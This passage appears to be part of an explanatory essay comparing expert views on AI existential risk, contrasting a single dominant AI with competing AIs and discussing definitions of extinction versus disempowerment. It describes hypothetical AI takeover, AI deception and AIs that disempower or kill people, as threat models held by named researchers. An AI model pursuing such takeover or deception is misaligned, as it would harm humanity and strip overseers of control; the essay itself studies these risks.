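Amadori and colleagues sort experts into three groups. The first expects whoever builds superintelligence to control it and dominate everyone else. The second expects humans to lose control, and the third expects AI to replace many workers without transforming the world. The groups help predict who will worry about AI, but the second includes both people who fear a sudden takeover by one AI, such as Yudkowsky, and people who fear a gradual handover to many, such as Critch.

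Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, complains that the online debate has become tribal, with people calling each other "doomer" or "accelerationist". These labels don't show which world someone thinks is deadlier either, since two "doomers" can disagree about whether rivals would make AI safer.

Four narrower questions explain more of the disagreement. The table shows which way people lean, including some who never directly compare the two worlds.

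| Question | Leaning towards yes | Doubtful, or assuming the opposite | What changes if the answer is yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will one AI soon gain a decisive advantage? | Soares; Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein (tentatively) | Hanson; Millidge; Wu; Bales (by assumption, at first) | A race ends early, so survival depends mostly on the winner's goals |
| Will AIs have at least a slight motive to keep existing people alive? | Christiano; Greenblatt | Soares and Yudkowsky; Thompson (by assumption) | A single AI looks much safer, while a race remains dangerous |
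| Can weaker parties defend themselves? | Buterin | Kokotajlo (in some cases) | Competing AIs look safer from attack, but not from pollution |
| Will AIs mostly do what their owners want? | Hibbard; Critch (in his slow scenario) | Soares and Yudkowsky; Thompson (by assumption) | The danger depends on the owners and whether they can agree |

For Soares, the number of AIs matters much less than whether any of them cares about people. Suppose he came to share Christiano's view that AIs will probably care slightly about people, but still expected one AI to win quickly. By the earlier figures for a patient ruler, he should then expect humanity to survive. If he instead changed his mind only about the speed of victory, he would expect a long race between AIs that don't care about people, and would still expect everyone to die.

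For Christiano it is nearly the reverse. He already thinks slight concern is fairly likely, so he worries most about a situation in which it isn't enough. If he became convinced that one AI would win before the race did much damage, his main reason for expecting extinction after a takeover would largely disappear.

Critch disagrees with both of them partly about what companies will do without outside pressure. In his interview with the Future of Life Institute, he predicts that companies will work hard to make each AI do what its user wants because they can sell the result. He is more worried about harm that no single company is responsible for. His example is a patient who gets a huge medical bill because the doctor's office, the insurer and the patient each thought somebody else had arranged approval.

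The comparison works well for pollution from a hundred companies but less well for two AIs, because each AI would know who else was responsible. It also assumes that companies will make their AIs obedient. If Soares is right that they can't, Critch's coordination problem may never arise.

Thompson's disagreement with Soares depends on whether AIs will keep needing what people produce, a question the table doesn't cover. Someone could accept every step of Thompson's reasoning and still agree with Soares about what happens once machines can replace people.

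### Death or the loss of a good future?

Some of the apparent disagreement is about what people want to avoid. Critch uses "existential risk" to mean only human extinction. He told the Future of Life Institute that people argue much less about what counts as extinction than about what is as bad as extinction. Bales, Carlsmith and Bostrom, who introduced the term, use it more broadly, so a permanent dictatorship over billions of healthy people would count.

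Because these definitions differ, two people can agree on the probability of every outcome and still disagree about which world carries more existential risk. Suppose a single AI has a 10% chance of causing extinction and a 50% chance of locking humanity into a bad but survivable future, and that the chances with competing AIs are 20% and 10%. Competing AIs are then twice as dangerous by Critch's definition (20% compared with 10%), but the single AI is twice as dangerous by Bostrom's (60% compared with 30%).

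*Multipolar AI is Underrated* lists seven dangers of a world with one centre of power. Three of them, accidents at a single point of failure, deception by an AI and pre-emptive war, could plausibly kill everyone. The other four are permanent bad values, institutional stagnation, corruption and totalitarian rule. These are good reasons to fear such a world, but people could live under all four for a very long time.

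Ordinary usage is just as unsettled. *Quick polls on AGI doom* asked readers for the mildest outcome they would still call doom. About 80% of the 21 people who answered didn't count disempowerment as doom. In one of the options, an AI overheats the Earth and more than 99.9999% of people die. This isn't extinction, because the AI saves about a thousand people in a bunker and their descendants eventually repopulate the planet.

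One commenter on the poll rejected the idea of such intermediate outcomes, arguing that people who are powerless, useless and in the way end up dead. For anyone who believes that, disempowerment leads to extinction, so the choice of definition hardly changes the answer. The choice matters a great deal for Christiano or Greenblatt, who think AIs might keep powerless people alive because it takes so few resources.
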